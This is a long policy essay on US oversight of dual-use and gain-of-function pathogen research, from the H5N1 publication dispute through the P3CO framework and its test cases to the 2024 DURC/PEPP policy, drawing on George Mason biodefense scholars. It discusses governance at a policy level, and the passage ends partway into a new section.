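# The George Mason Biodefense Program on the Oversight of Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function Research

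## The H5N1 dispute and dual-use research as a wicked problem

The Biodefense Graduate Program at George Mason University's Schar School of Policy and Government, in Virginia, offers master's and doctoral degrees in biodefense, the field concerned with protecting people against biological threats. The university says the program aims to prepare students to work where health, science and security meet, and to bridge the gap between science and policy. Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist with a doctorate from MIT, became the program's deputy director in 2007 and its director in 2015. He is also editor-in-chief of the Pandora Report, its weekly newsletter and website. Students write many of the newsletter's news summaries, while Koblentz's own positions on research oversight are in the articles he signs.

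Dual-use research is research done for peaceful ends whose results could also be misused to cause harm. Taken literally, that includes much of biology. Imperiale (2012), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave the example of the polymerase chain reaction, the standard technique for copying DNA, which transformed medical diagnosis but could also be used maliciously. US policy therefore singles out a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). A 2007 report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, defined it as research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, animals, the environment or materiel. "Reasonably" and "directly" both call for judgement, and Imperiale found the definition very subjective.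 A reviewer must also decide whether to consider a state, a terrorist group or a lone attacker, since each has different motives.

Gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it has nothing to do with pandemics, and the policy dispute concerns the few experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces a decade of confusion to the difference between the term's broad and narrow meanings. In 2013, US health officials used it for studies that make a virus more transmissible or virulent in mammals, or that change the range of hosts it infects, while biologists continued to use it far more broadly.

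### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is an avian influenza virus that has killed millions of birds and occasionally infects people. Between 2003 and mid-2014 it made 667 people ill, 393 of whom died, but there was no evidence that it could keep spreading from person to person. In 2011, two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported modified forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*. US officials asked the NSABB what the journals should do.

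The George W. Bush administration created the board in 2004, following a National Academy of Sciences study, but gave it no power over publication. The board had ruled on one earlier case. In 2005, it quickly supported publication of work that recreated the 1918 influenza virus, and few outsiders noticed (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014, *Restricted Science*). The oversight system it proposed in June 2007 was still awaiting an official response in late 2011 (Rappert, 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*). So when the H5N1 papers arrived, the United States had a definition of worrying research but no general procedure for dealing with it.

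The review *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously to recommend that the journals publish the general finding but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Public health officials and others with a legitimate need would receive those details privately. The board reasoned that a state, a group or an individual could misuse the full results, and that the benefits of publishing them seemed limited.

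Many influenza researchers wanted everything published, while other scientists sided with the board. Some supporters of publication argued that health authorities could use the specific results to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but others answered that surveillance was too weak for this. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in this type of experiment, which they later extended to a year, but they continued to defend the work as safe and important. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva, after which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication, according to the news feature *One Study, Two Paths*.

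The board reversed itself in March. By then it had received revised manuscripts, and the researchers had said publicly that their viruses were less lethal than first reported. NIH had also told the members that selective sharing was unworkable. One of them, the geneticist Ken Berns, explained that no agency was willing to take it on. The board therefore had to choose between full publication and none. It recommended full publication of one paper unanimously and of the other by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government still required an export licence for Fouchier's paper, under European rules against the spread of weapons. Both papers were in print by July.

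The board's preferred answer was never tried because there was no one to run it. The vote that replaced it covered only the two manuscripts and left open how to handle future ones.

### What makes a problem wicked

In *Dual-Use Research as a Wicked Problem*, Koblentz (2014) tried to explain why the H5N1 dispute had been so hard to settle. He took the term "wicked problem" from the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who popularized it in 1973 in writing about social problems such as poverty and urban development. A wicked problem is one whose structure makes it resist lasting solutions.

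The argument is that many parties have a stake in the issue and, because they come from organisations and disciplines with different values, they disagree about both what the problem is and what to do about it. The usual method of policy analysis (state the problem, collect data, compare options) therefore has no agreed starting point. Meanwhile, budgets and politics shift, and people enter the process, leave it or change their minds. There can be no definitive solution without a definitive statement of the problem, and the work stops when the parties run out of time, money or energy. Whatever they settle on affects other areas of policy, often in ways nobody foresaw, and draws in new parties with new complaints.

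Koblentz drew heavily on Roberts (2000), *Wicked Problems and Network Approaches to Resolution*, a work of public management that classifies problems by how far people agree on the problem and its solution. A problem is simple if people agree on both, as when mechanics agree on what is wrong with a machine and how to repair it. It is complex if they agree on the problem but not the solution, as when a town agrees that its pupils are not learning but argues over money, teachers and vouchers. Roberts calls a problem wicked when people agree on neither.

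The H5N1 dispute fits that last description fairly well. Supporters of the experiments saw a question of pandemic preparedness and wanted to know whether the virus could spread between mammals. Opponents saw the danger of a laboratory accident, or of a terrorist or rogue scientist repeating the work. Koblentz also quotes two congressional researchers who found that the issues cut across security, science, health, export and international policy, so that a decision made to serve one of these could harm another. This is most of his evidence that dual-use research is a wicked problem. He says it has "all of the signs" of one but does not go through the signs one at a time.

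### Four ways of coping

People can manage a wicked problem even if nobody can solve it. Koblentz bases the choice of strategy on whether a few parties or many hold the power to decide, and whether the parties fight over that power. Concentrated power allows an authoritative strategy if it is uncontested and a hegemonic one if it is contested. Dispersed power produces competition when it is contested and leaves room for collaboration when it is not.

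Under an authoritative strategy, the other parties hand the problem to a small group of experts. This is quick and looks objective, but experts can be wrong or take too narrow a view. Koblentz's example is the NSABB, which led American work on dual-use oversight, education and outreach from 2005 to 2012.

In a hegemonic strategy, one party is strong enough to impose its own definition of the problem and its remedy without the consent of others. In late 2004 Congress, alarmed by advances in gene synthesis, made it illegal to synthesise variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The law also covered any derivative of variola major containing more than 85 percent of its gene sequence. Scientists objected that related viruses are so similar that the wording could cripple research on smallpox vaccines. Koblentz called the law a heavy-handed attempt to "tame" the problem by outlawing one use of a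 technology.

In a competitive strategy, each side treats the other's gain as its own loss. Competition can produce new ideas and keeps any one party from entrenching itself, but it tends to end in stalemate. Koblentz regards this strategy as the default in American politics and sees the H5N1 dispute as marking a shift to it from the authoritative approach. The dispute spread from the NSABB and a small circle of biosecurity specialists to the WHO, politicians, publishers and the wider community of influenza researchers. Anthony Fauci, then director of the NIH's infectious disease institute, told influenza scientists that they could no longer be "the only players in the discussion." The government also removed the authority to review dual-use experiments from the NSABB's charter, and as of August 2014, when Koblentz was writing, the board had not met since late 2012.

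Koblentz added the hegemonic cell, which is not among Roberts's three strategies. Roberts doesn't ask whether anyone contests concentrated power; in her scheme, it leads directly to the authoritative approach, which she also describes as taming. The extra cell is useful because researchers who accept a board's judgement are in a different position from researchers who resent a statute. But the distinction is small, since Roberts counted coercive power among the possible grounds of authority, so long as the others acquiesce.

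Koblentz favours collaboration because it lets the parties achieve things that none could manage alone, and he expects the resulting policies to last longer because more people accept them. Repeated dealings build trust, and linking unrelated issues can give everyone something to gain. He wants intensive dialogue, meaning an effort to reach a shared understanding of the problem before anyone bargains or votes. He also wants a "collaborative capacity builder", a term from Edward Weber and Anne Khademian's work on public administration. This is a person or organisation that brings together the knowledge the parties hold separately and keeps them working together over the long term. Koblentz proposes no candidate, but legal authority, valued expertise or a reputation as an honest broker could each qualify someone for the role.

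He acknowledges that collaboration has drawbacks. More parties mean more meetings and slower decisions, and each party has practical knowledge from its own work that outsiders find hard to absorb. People tend to accept these drawbacks only after other approaches have not worked, so they "fail into collaboration." He leaves out a worse outcome that Roberts lists, in which dialogue turns into debate and then long conflict, and positions can end up harder than they were at the start.

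A bigger difficulty is that the table reserves collaboration for problems without a struggle over power, and Koblentz had just classified the H5N1 dispute as a problem with one. His recommendation therefore depends on dialogue ending that struggle first. Dialogue may be able to do that, but he gives a dual-use example for each of the other three strategies and none for collaboration.

Events also soon counted against his remark that the authoritative strategy had "run its course." In October 2014, two months after the article appeared, the White House paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and began a formal deliberation. Part of the deliberation looked collaborative, with two international symposia at the National Academies and public comment. The rest was familiar expert advice, including a study by a revived NSABB. An interagency group then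 wrote the policy that became the 2017 framework.

### Is the label any use?

Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts, who saw few problems, if any, as having all the attributes that define a wicked problem. Peters and Tarpey think overuse has stretched the concept, though single attributes can still help in understanding a problem. Koblentz is open to this criticism because he claims "all of the signs" without checking them.

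A more practical objection is that the label discourages people from solving the parts they can. Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, describe how practitioners close some sub-questions of an unruly issue and open others until they have a partial answer they can act on, and then act on it. The Institute for Futures Studies, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, blames the concept for an outdated pessimism about what social science can achieve.

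The aftermath of the H5N1 dispute gives this objection some force. Shortly after the board's reversal in March 2012, the government issued a policy for reviewing federally funded research with any of 15 agents and toxins, if the work was likely to have any of seven listed effects. Epstein notes that this policy would have caught both H5N1 projects at the proposal stage. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services added a framework for funding work that makes H5N1 transmissible among mammals. The framework set seven mandatory criteria and required review above the funding agency. That August the department extended it to H7N9, another avian influenza. Officials thus dealt with part of the dual-use problem without any agreement on what the problem was. Koblentz's article mentions neither measure, yet Epstein treats the 2013 framework as the basis of every later US policy on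 enhancing potential pandemic viruses.

Defenders of the concept can accept much of this. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, drop the language of solving altogether. They would judge a policy by whether it makes progress, and would match the type of collaboration to the type of problem. By that standard, the 2012 and 2013 measures succeeded in managing a wicked problem, and the rules have been rewritten repeatedly since then, as the theory would predict. This defence works, but if partial rules and full collaboration both count as good management, calling the problem wicked no longer helps anyone choose between them. Noordegraaf, Douglas and colleagues (2019), in *Weaknesses of wickedness*, attribute the theory's popularity to how it joins uncertain, political issues to hopeful strategies of networks, trust and learning, and Koblentz's remedy is one such strategy.

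*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014), published in the same journal collection as his article, offers a competing diagnosis. It treats the H5N1 affair as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the government) relies on another (the scientists) that knows more about the work. Imperiale's account supports this diagnosis on one point. NIH had paid for both projects and administered the NSABB, yet it still seemed to be caught off guard when the manuscripts appeared. A funder can ask better questions before awarding a grant even if the parties don't all share a vision.

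### Deciding by risk and benefit

In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group urged a curb on creating potential pandemic pathogens, meaning pathogens judged likely to spread uncontrollably among humans and cause serious disease. They wanted the curb to last until someone had produced a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks and benefits and had compared the work with safer approaches. A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research is safe and essential, and that risk-benefit analyses are hard to get right because the research often produces unexpected results.

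Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, sets out the reasoning behind such assessments. One lists the ways in which people might use a piece of research, multiplies the probability of each by the good or harm it would do, and adds up the results. With benefits $b_i$ at probabilities $p_i$ and harms $h_j$ at probabilities $q_j$, the expected value is

$$\sum_i p_i b_i - \sum_j q_j h_j$$

Both the risks and the benefits are hard to estimate. As a hypothetical example, suppose a release would kill ten million people. If the probability of a release is one in ten thousand, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths; if it is one in a million, the expected toll is 10. Nobody could have told the NSABB in 2011 which probability was closer to the truth. On the benefits, Evans points out that an influenza study leads to fewer deaths only if companies can make enough vaccine from it and health services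 can deliver that vaccine where a pandemic starts.

He also doubts that any single group can make the estimate fairly, because people give too much weight to benefits that are close and personally meaningful, such as a scientist's enjoyment of the work, and too little to distant effects on strangers. That is a reason to involve more parties, which Koblentz already favored. Newman and Head (2017), in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, looked at climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing, all disputes with plenty of science in them, and concluded that more information is unlikely to be enough to settle them. Even so, an explicit estimate has an advantage over dialogue because it makes people write down their assumptions, which others can then challenge.

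Researchers in the program also disagree about one of those assumptions, the chance that someone could use published results to make a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the program's deputy director, emphasizes tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people cannot fully express in writing. She and Fye argued in 2014 that fears over the H5N1 papers were exaggerated, and criticized the NSABB for never interviewing the people who had done the laboratory work. They cite a synthetic-biology project in which an expert obtained 2,000 successful results, while a colleague working beside her with the same reagents obtained 20. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) extends the argument to artificial intelligence, because AI instructions are still only written information and a novice cannot tell when they are wrong. She notes that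 a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan had detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon, but still needed five years and the original designers on site to produce it. She would prioritize export controls and inspections over early regulation of new technologies. Her historical evidence shows how much skill mattered before AI tools existed, but leaves open how much of that skill they can now supply. Her argument also applies far more to deliberate misuse than to accidents, because a laboratory that can enhance a virus already has the skill she describes.

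### An accepted answer or a right one

Near the end of his article, Koblentz writes, drawing on Daniel Yankelovich's book on dialogue, that getting the right answer matters less than having the stakeholders accept whatever solution emerges. That works for a dispute over a town plan, where the people who accept the answer are mostly the people who will live with it, but a pandemic would harm people who never knew about the discussions. And however people define the problem, whether a virus escapes and how many people it kills do not depend on who agreed to the experiment.

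His position has some merit. In March 2012 nobody could prove what the right answer was, and six board members voted against the majority on one of the papers after reading the same material. Researchers' acceptance of the rules also matters for safety, because they can avoid rules they reject, and a national rule protects very few people if it sends the work abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye note that when Fouchier published a follow-up study, he stated that NIH had not funded it, and they warn that other scientists may avoid American funding for fear of being blocked.

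But what a group will accept depends on who belongs to it. Imperiale observed that the Geneva meeting, made up largely of scientists, reached a different conclusion from the more mixed NSABB. The comparison is loose, since the H5N1 researchers were revising their account of the viruses' lethality at about the same time, but it should worry anyone who treats agreement as the test of a good decision. Imperiale proposed a wider, international body that includes the public, with the burden on researchers to show that the risks of releasing their results are insignificant. Widening the group helps, though it cannot include everyone a pandemic would affect.

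Koblentz's case for bringing the parties together holds despite this objection, but his ranking of acceptance above correctness does not, at least for experiments that could start a pandemic. Those experiments should have to meet some conditions whatever the participants agree. The 2013 framework already contained one such condition, which ruled out funding if a less risky method could feasibly answer the same scientific question.

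## The P3CO framework and the cases that tested it

The 2013 framework applied to two kinds of bird flu, but its successor, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted in December 2017, could apply to any pathogen. The new framework resulted from the funding pause of October 2014, which covered projects likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The pause applied to every agency and was to last until the government had a new policy. An agency head could exempt only work that was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security.

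During the pause the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific analysed the risks and benefits of such research for the government. In May 2016 the NSABB recommended selecting projects for extra review according to the pathogen an experiment would produce, whatever the researchers started with. Earlier rules had listed particular viruses. Epstein, a former White House biosecurity official, considers the change a significant advance. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) put most of the board's advice into guidance for all departments in January 2017. HHS then wrote its own version, the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework, and could fund the work again. No other department wrote one, so the pause stayed in force for the rest of the government.

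### How a proposal goes through review

Review comes before funding and starts from two definitions. A pathogen is a potential pandemic pathogen (PPP) if it is likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people, and also likely to be highly virulent and cause significant illness or death. An enhanced PPP is one that results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The original pathogen need not be a PPP or even infect humans. A virus recovered from nature never counts as enhanced, however dangerous it is.

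OSTP exempted surveillance, such as sampling and sequencing, and work to develop or produce vaccines. The NSABB had said that neither would usually need review, but it wanted review of any study that generated a pathogen with the two dangerous properties. OSTP's wording exempted even such a study if its purpose was surveillance or a vaccine.

Everything else depends on what reviewers can "reasonably anticipate", because the pathogen doesn't exist yet. Some researchers object that nobody can know a new virus's properties in advance, and that the experiment would be pointless if they could. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on a forecast, because otherwise someone would have to do the experiment to find out whether it should go ahead.

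A committee at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds research on infectious disease, makes the first forecast. It examines proposals involving potential pandemic pathogens and decides which of them need review by the department. *High Risk Research* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, lists the options researchers then have: go on to departmental review, change or remove the work that triggered it, or submit a new proposal. The department's count does not include teams that drop the experiment at this stage.

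If the team continues, a review group at HHS examines its analysis of risks and benefits and its plan for reducing the risks. The framework has eight criteria:

- Independent experts have found the project scientifically sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
- No feasible and equally effective method would answer the question at less risk.
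- The researchers and their institution can work safely and respond to accidents and security breaches.
- They will communicate the results responsibly.
- The funding arrangement allows continuing oversight.
- The project is ethically justifiable.

Epstein thinks the most important criterion is that the pathogen be a credible source of a future human pandemic. If a pathogen would be very unlikely to arise outside the laboratory, studying it protects almost nobody, while creating it adds a new danger. Under OSTP's guidance a project should satisfy all eight criteria, but HHS wrote that its reviewers would "consider" them along with other factors. That wording seems to let reviewers trade one criterion against another, though it is unclear whether they ever did. A refusal by HHS is binding, but an approval, which can come with conditions, permits the agency to fund the project without requiring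 it to.

### Four projects

As of July 2025, HHS had reviewed four projects under this process, according to GAO. Two had been frozen since the 2014 pause, and reviewers approved them after asking for changes to increase the benefits and lower the risks. A third, submitted in 2019, received funding only for the parts that involved no enhanced pathogen. HHS refused the fourth, which consisted mainly of enhanced-pathogen work, in 2024.

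People who had helped write the policy expected the total to be higher. Epstein compares it with a survey of biosafety professionals by Gillum and colleagues, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution, but the answers still suggest that dozens of institutions did such research. Either many of these professionals misunderstood the definition or most of the research escaped review. The survey doesn't show which, but either would be a failure of the framework, because biosafety staff are among the people who have to recognise the work it covers.

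In 2023 Koblentz and Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's executive chair, argued that the government should replace the P3CO framework. They want a national policy that covers all relevant research, whoever funds it, and a new national agency to run it. They also want a comprehensive analysis of the risks from potential pandemic pathogens and clear guidance on which research the policy covers. Reviewers would need a rigorous way to weigh risks against benefits, and criteria for deciding which safety and security measures each project requires. Becker's Hospital Review's *US biosafety and pathogen research needs more oversight, experts say* reported that the two have also appeared together as expert witnesses on pathogen research.

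Their proposal covers research with potential pandemic pathogens, a much narrower category than gain-of-function research. "Gain of function" is a poor basis for oversight because it includes so much harmless work. The 2017 rules had already dropped the term, but people still used it in public debate, and the confusion was worst over a grant for research in Wuhan.

### What NIH expected from the Wuhan experiments

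EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied viruses in wildlife, held an NIH grant to investigate the risk of bat coronaviruses infecting people. Some of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where researchers made chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different viruses. They tested these in mice engineered to carry a human receptor.

NIH decided that the 2014 pause did not apply to the original grant and that P3CO did not apply to its renewal. Both times, it required the Wuhan team to stop and report it if a chimeric virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the unmodified one. NIH officials evidently thought enhancement was possible, though not likely enough to require review. But the condition applied only after the virus had been made, and it relied on the grant holder to report. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported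 that mice infected with one chimera had become sicker. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018.

At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci denied it. As Epstein explains, Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that required P3CO review. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to decide that the work did not require review, given how much judgement the rules require. NIH says the viruses in the project were genetically too different from SARS-CoV-2 to have produced it.

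That answers the charge that this grant caused the pandemic, but it doesn't show that NIH was right to skip departmental review. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, turned down a related coronavirus proposal from EcoHealth in 2018, but agencies turn down proposals for many reasons, so the rejection proves little about P3CO. A better argument for clear guidance is that NIH could apply the rules in good faith and reasonable people could still be unsure whether it had applied them correctly.

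In *Origins of COVID-19*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Koblentz (2024) called natural spillover from animals the most likely cause of the pandemic. He added that nobody could rule out a laboratory or research-related origin, and blamed this on weak biorisk management around the world and China's lack of transparency. He argued that the pandemic, whatever its origin, showed what could happen if an engineered pathogen escaped. He also noted that the last known cases of smallpox, in 1978, and of SARS, in 2004, both came from laboratory exposures, and that both viruses spread to a few people outside the laboratory.

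He is right that the argument for reform doesn't require COVID-19 to have come from a laboratory, because it concerns the chance of a future accident. Still, a confirmed laboratory origin would be a strong reason to raise any estimate of that chance. His older examples show that pathogens escape, but none involved enhanced pathogens. GAO found no source that definitively attributed an outbreak or illness to this kind of enhancement research, although one of the eight experts it interviewed believed COVID-19 was such a case "beyond a reasonable doubt".

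A dispute over mpox research in the government's own laboratories raised the same question of who makes the first judgement. In 2022 a NIAID scientist said publicly that his team planned to combine features of a deadlier lineage of the virus with the milder one then spreading worldwide. Republicans on a House committee demanded to know how officials had reviewed the plan. HHS answered that nobody had carried out the experiment, but it later emerged that an NIH biosafety committee had approved it in 2015. P3CO did not exist then, and the funding pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS.

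Even under P3CO, the answer would not have been obvious, because mpox spreads mainly through close contact and a reviewer could conclude that a deadlier version still wouldn't be "highly transmissible". GAO reports that an internal review body decides whether a project in HHS's own laboratories might involve an enhanced pathogen and should go to the department. The agency that wants to do the research therefore also decides whether anyone outside the agency reviews it.

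### Research paid for with private money

In 2022 scientists at Boston University reported a chimeric coronavirus that combined part of the Omicron variant with an early strain of SARS-CoV-2. It killed 80 percent of the mice in one experiment, whereas Omicron killed none. The university responded that the early strain had killed all the mice, so the chimera was less dangerous than that parent. It also said that its biosafety committee and the city's health authorities had approved the work. The two sides compared the chimera with different parents, and the 2017 definition of an enhanced pathogen doesn't specify which one to use.

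The university also argued that P3CO did not apply because private money had paid for the experiment, even though the laboratory received NIH funding. Koblentz called this an important loophole. He asked Congress to let agencies make federal funding conditional on oversight of all of an institution's life science research, including privately funded work. He acknowledged that this change would not cover laboratories that receive no federal money. The wider policy that he and Casagrande propose would cover them, but the executive branch cannot impose it without authority from Congress.

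The synthesis of horsepox virus exposed a wider gap in dual-use oversight. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, paid University of Alberta scientists to recreate the virus, which experts had considered extinct for decades, as the basis for a smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not a significant human disease, so the result would not have met the P3CO definition even if HHS had funded the work. The worry was that the work might make it easier to recreate variola, the related virus that causes smallpox. *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus* (Imperiale, 2018) described the debate as a choice between the benefit of a new vaccine and the risk of smallpox returning to a largely unvaccinated population.

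In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) challenged the claimed benefits of the horsepox project. He found a weak scientific basis for using horsepox as a vaccine and an even weaker business case that the project would lead to a licensed product. This approach was useful because people can check claims about a vaccine and its market more easily than they can estimate the chance that someone will misuse a method.

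Noyce and Evans, who did the work, agreed in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that it was dual-use research of concern. They also said it showed that probably no virus is beyond the reach of synthetic biology. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* rejects that kind of demonstration as a reason to do such an experiment, since it would justify creating a new pandemic risk just to prove that the risk exists. *Synthetic viruses* (Thiel, 2018), by contrast, argues that the publication did not much change the likelihood of smallpox returning. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) uses the dispute to examine how hard it is to forecast the risks and benefits of a discovery.

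If Thiel is right, this one paper did little harm. But no American official had to assess that harm beforehand, and Koblentz's funding condition would have mattered only if the Canadian university took U.S. federal money and the condition applied abroad. A national law could place duties on an American sponsor such as Tonix, but only if it did so explicitly.

### What HHS tells the public

In January 2019, news reports revealed that HHS had approved new experiments under P3CO. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* points out that the department had neither announced the approvals nor described how it reached them. In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS disclose more about who its reviewers are and how they apply the criteria, and that it develop standard terms for identifying relevant proposals. HHS had done neither by December 2025. According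 to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, the 2023 recommendations of GAO and the NSABB both called for clearer language, more transparency and oversight of privately funded work.

HHS now has a web page that describes the four reviewed projects in general terms. In its 2026 study, GAO found that HHS's written procedures for assessing risk were consistent with federal biosafety guidance, but that the department left much of the outcome unpublished. NIH told GAO that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by the older DURC policies. In a December 2024 report to the White House, HHS agencies described the risks of their DURC projects and the measures taken against those risks, but the public received no such account. Officials at two HHS agencies told GAO they would support publishing general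 figures, including how many proposals they had turned down because of risk.

GAO recommended publishing this information regularly, with allowance for security. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. It said it had suspended all "dangerous gain-of-function research" under a May 2025 executive order, and promised transparency once a new policy was in place.

The audit gives only limited reassurance about the reviews themselves. GAO did not check whether agencies followed their procedures, and it left out subawards, in which a grant holder passes money to another institution, as EcoHealth had done with the Wuhan laboratory.

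### How much research to review

On 27 April 2022 NIH held a public listening session on the framework, inviting comment on its strengths and weaknesses and on whether it covered the right research (*Virtual Meeting and Listening Session Agenda*, 2022). Many speakers wanted stricter oversight, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Risky ‘gain-of-function’ studies need stricter guidance, say US researchers* (2022), which also notes that *Nature* quoted Koblentz in its coverage. Many virologists disagreed. *Virologists push back on more regulation of viruses made more lethal*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes their opposition at a public meeting on the rules.

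Their objections became more specific when the NSABB proposed to widen the definition in early 2023. COVID-19 had shown that a virus of modest virulence could do enormous damage, so the board wanted to cover pathogens that were "moderately or highly" transmissible or virulent. It added that the pathogens must pose a severe threat to public health, health systems or national security. It also wanted to end the exemptions for surveillance and vaccines.

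*Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, a response by virologists, called this a massive expansion of federal oversight. They warned that unless the government clearly defined which experiments needed review, unnecessary reviews would obstruct important research and leave the country less prepared for new diseases. They were especially worried about losing the exemptions, because surveillance has to keep pace with an outbreak and even a fast review could delay work to characterise a new variant or update the yearly flu vaccines. They asked whether the rapid progress on COVID-19 vaccines would have been possible under such rules.

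Delay is a real drawback, but its size would depend on how many projects the new definition covered, and the virologists' warning does not establish that number. A useful purpose also does not make a dangerous pathogen safe. The benefits of enhancement research are disputed too. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Under an exemption based on purpose, researchers do not have to show that their work will produce the benefits they hope for.

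The virologists, like Koblentz and Casagrande, want a clear statement of what needs review. The rest of their disagreement is narrower than it looks, because how many pathogens a rule covers is a separate question from whose funding brings research under it. Congress could close the gap that Boston University relied on by applying the existing definition to privately funded work, without adding any surveillance or vaccine project to the list.

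## The 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens

OSTP settled part of this argument on 6 May 2024, when it issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024). Agencies and institutions had a year to prepare. The new policy combined the 2017 guidance behind P3CO with two older policies on dual-use research of concern. It applied to every federal agency that funds the research it covers, whereas P3CO had applied only to HHS.

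Under the older of the two DURC policies, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), funding agencies checked their own projects against a list of 15 agents and seven effects. If an agency found research of concern, it worked out a plan with the researchers to reduce the risk. If no plan was good enough, it could ask them to leave details out of a publication, or it could classify the work or stop funding it.

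A 2014 policy then required universities and other institutions to review the same kinds of work themselves. OSTP had asked the public whether to cover more agents. According to OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), 11 of the 18 comments on this point favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, and the other seven a wider one. OSTP kept the list at 15 agents because these reviews would be new to many institutions.

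### Two categories

Category 1 of the 2024 policy covers dual-use research of concern. A project falls into this category if it uses a listed agent or toxin, if experts can reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, and if reviewers judge that someone could misuse the results to do serious harm. The list includes all select agents (the pathogens and toxins whose possession US law regulates), everything in the highest of NIH's four risk groups for human pathogens, and most of the group below it, with exceptions that include HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium. The nine outcomes are greater transmissibility, virulence, toxicity or stability; a changed host range; escape from diagnostic tests, from drugs and vaccines, or from existing immunity; and greater susceptibility in the host population.

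The 2024 policy also widened the definition of DURC. The 2012 version covered results that someone could "directly" misapply with "broad" consequences. The 2024 version drops both words and covers results that could do harm "with no, or only minor, modification". The new list also drops the 2012 exception for work that disrupts immunity when there is a clinical or agricultural reason for it.

Category 2 covers work with pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs). The pathogen must be likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread and would probably cause moderate to severe disease. This threshold is lower than P3CO's and is of the kind the NSABB had recommended. The work must also be likely to make the pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in humans. Making, using or transferring an eradicated pandemic virus, such as smallpox, falls into Category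 2 even without enhancement. A project that fits both categories goes into Category 2.

The accompanying *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) uses an average of more than one new infection per infected person as a benchmark for "wide and uncontrollable" spread. The SARS virus of 2003 has pandemic potential by this standard. Ebola and H5N1 do not in their natural forms, but a laboratory change could bring either into Category 2. The virus that causes COVID-19 had pandemic potential in early 2020 but, under the guidance, had lost it by May 2024 because of vaccines and widespread immunity. This makes sense, but it means that whether a virus has pandemic potential can change during a grant.

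The policy also defines "reasonably anticipated", which caused much trouble under P3CO. The term covers outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy sets no numerical threshold, so two committees could still disagree about the same experiment.

These rules clarify some of the earlier disputes. The guidance's examples of Category 1 work include an mpox experiment much like the one that alarmed House Republicans in 2022, so NIH would have to review such a proposal but HHS would not. Horsepox is not on the Category 1 list and is not a serious human disease, so repeating that project would apparently still not require review. Surveillance and vaccine work is no longer exempt outright. It is "not typically" in Category 2, but researchers must watch for unexpected results that would put it there. In an emergency,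 the head of a department can suspend the reviews for a particular agent for 180 days at a time, which partly addresses the virologists' worry about delay during an outbreak.

### One proposal, from laboratory to department

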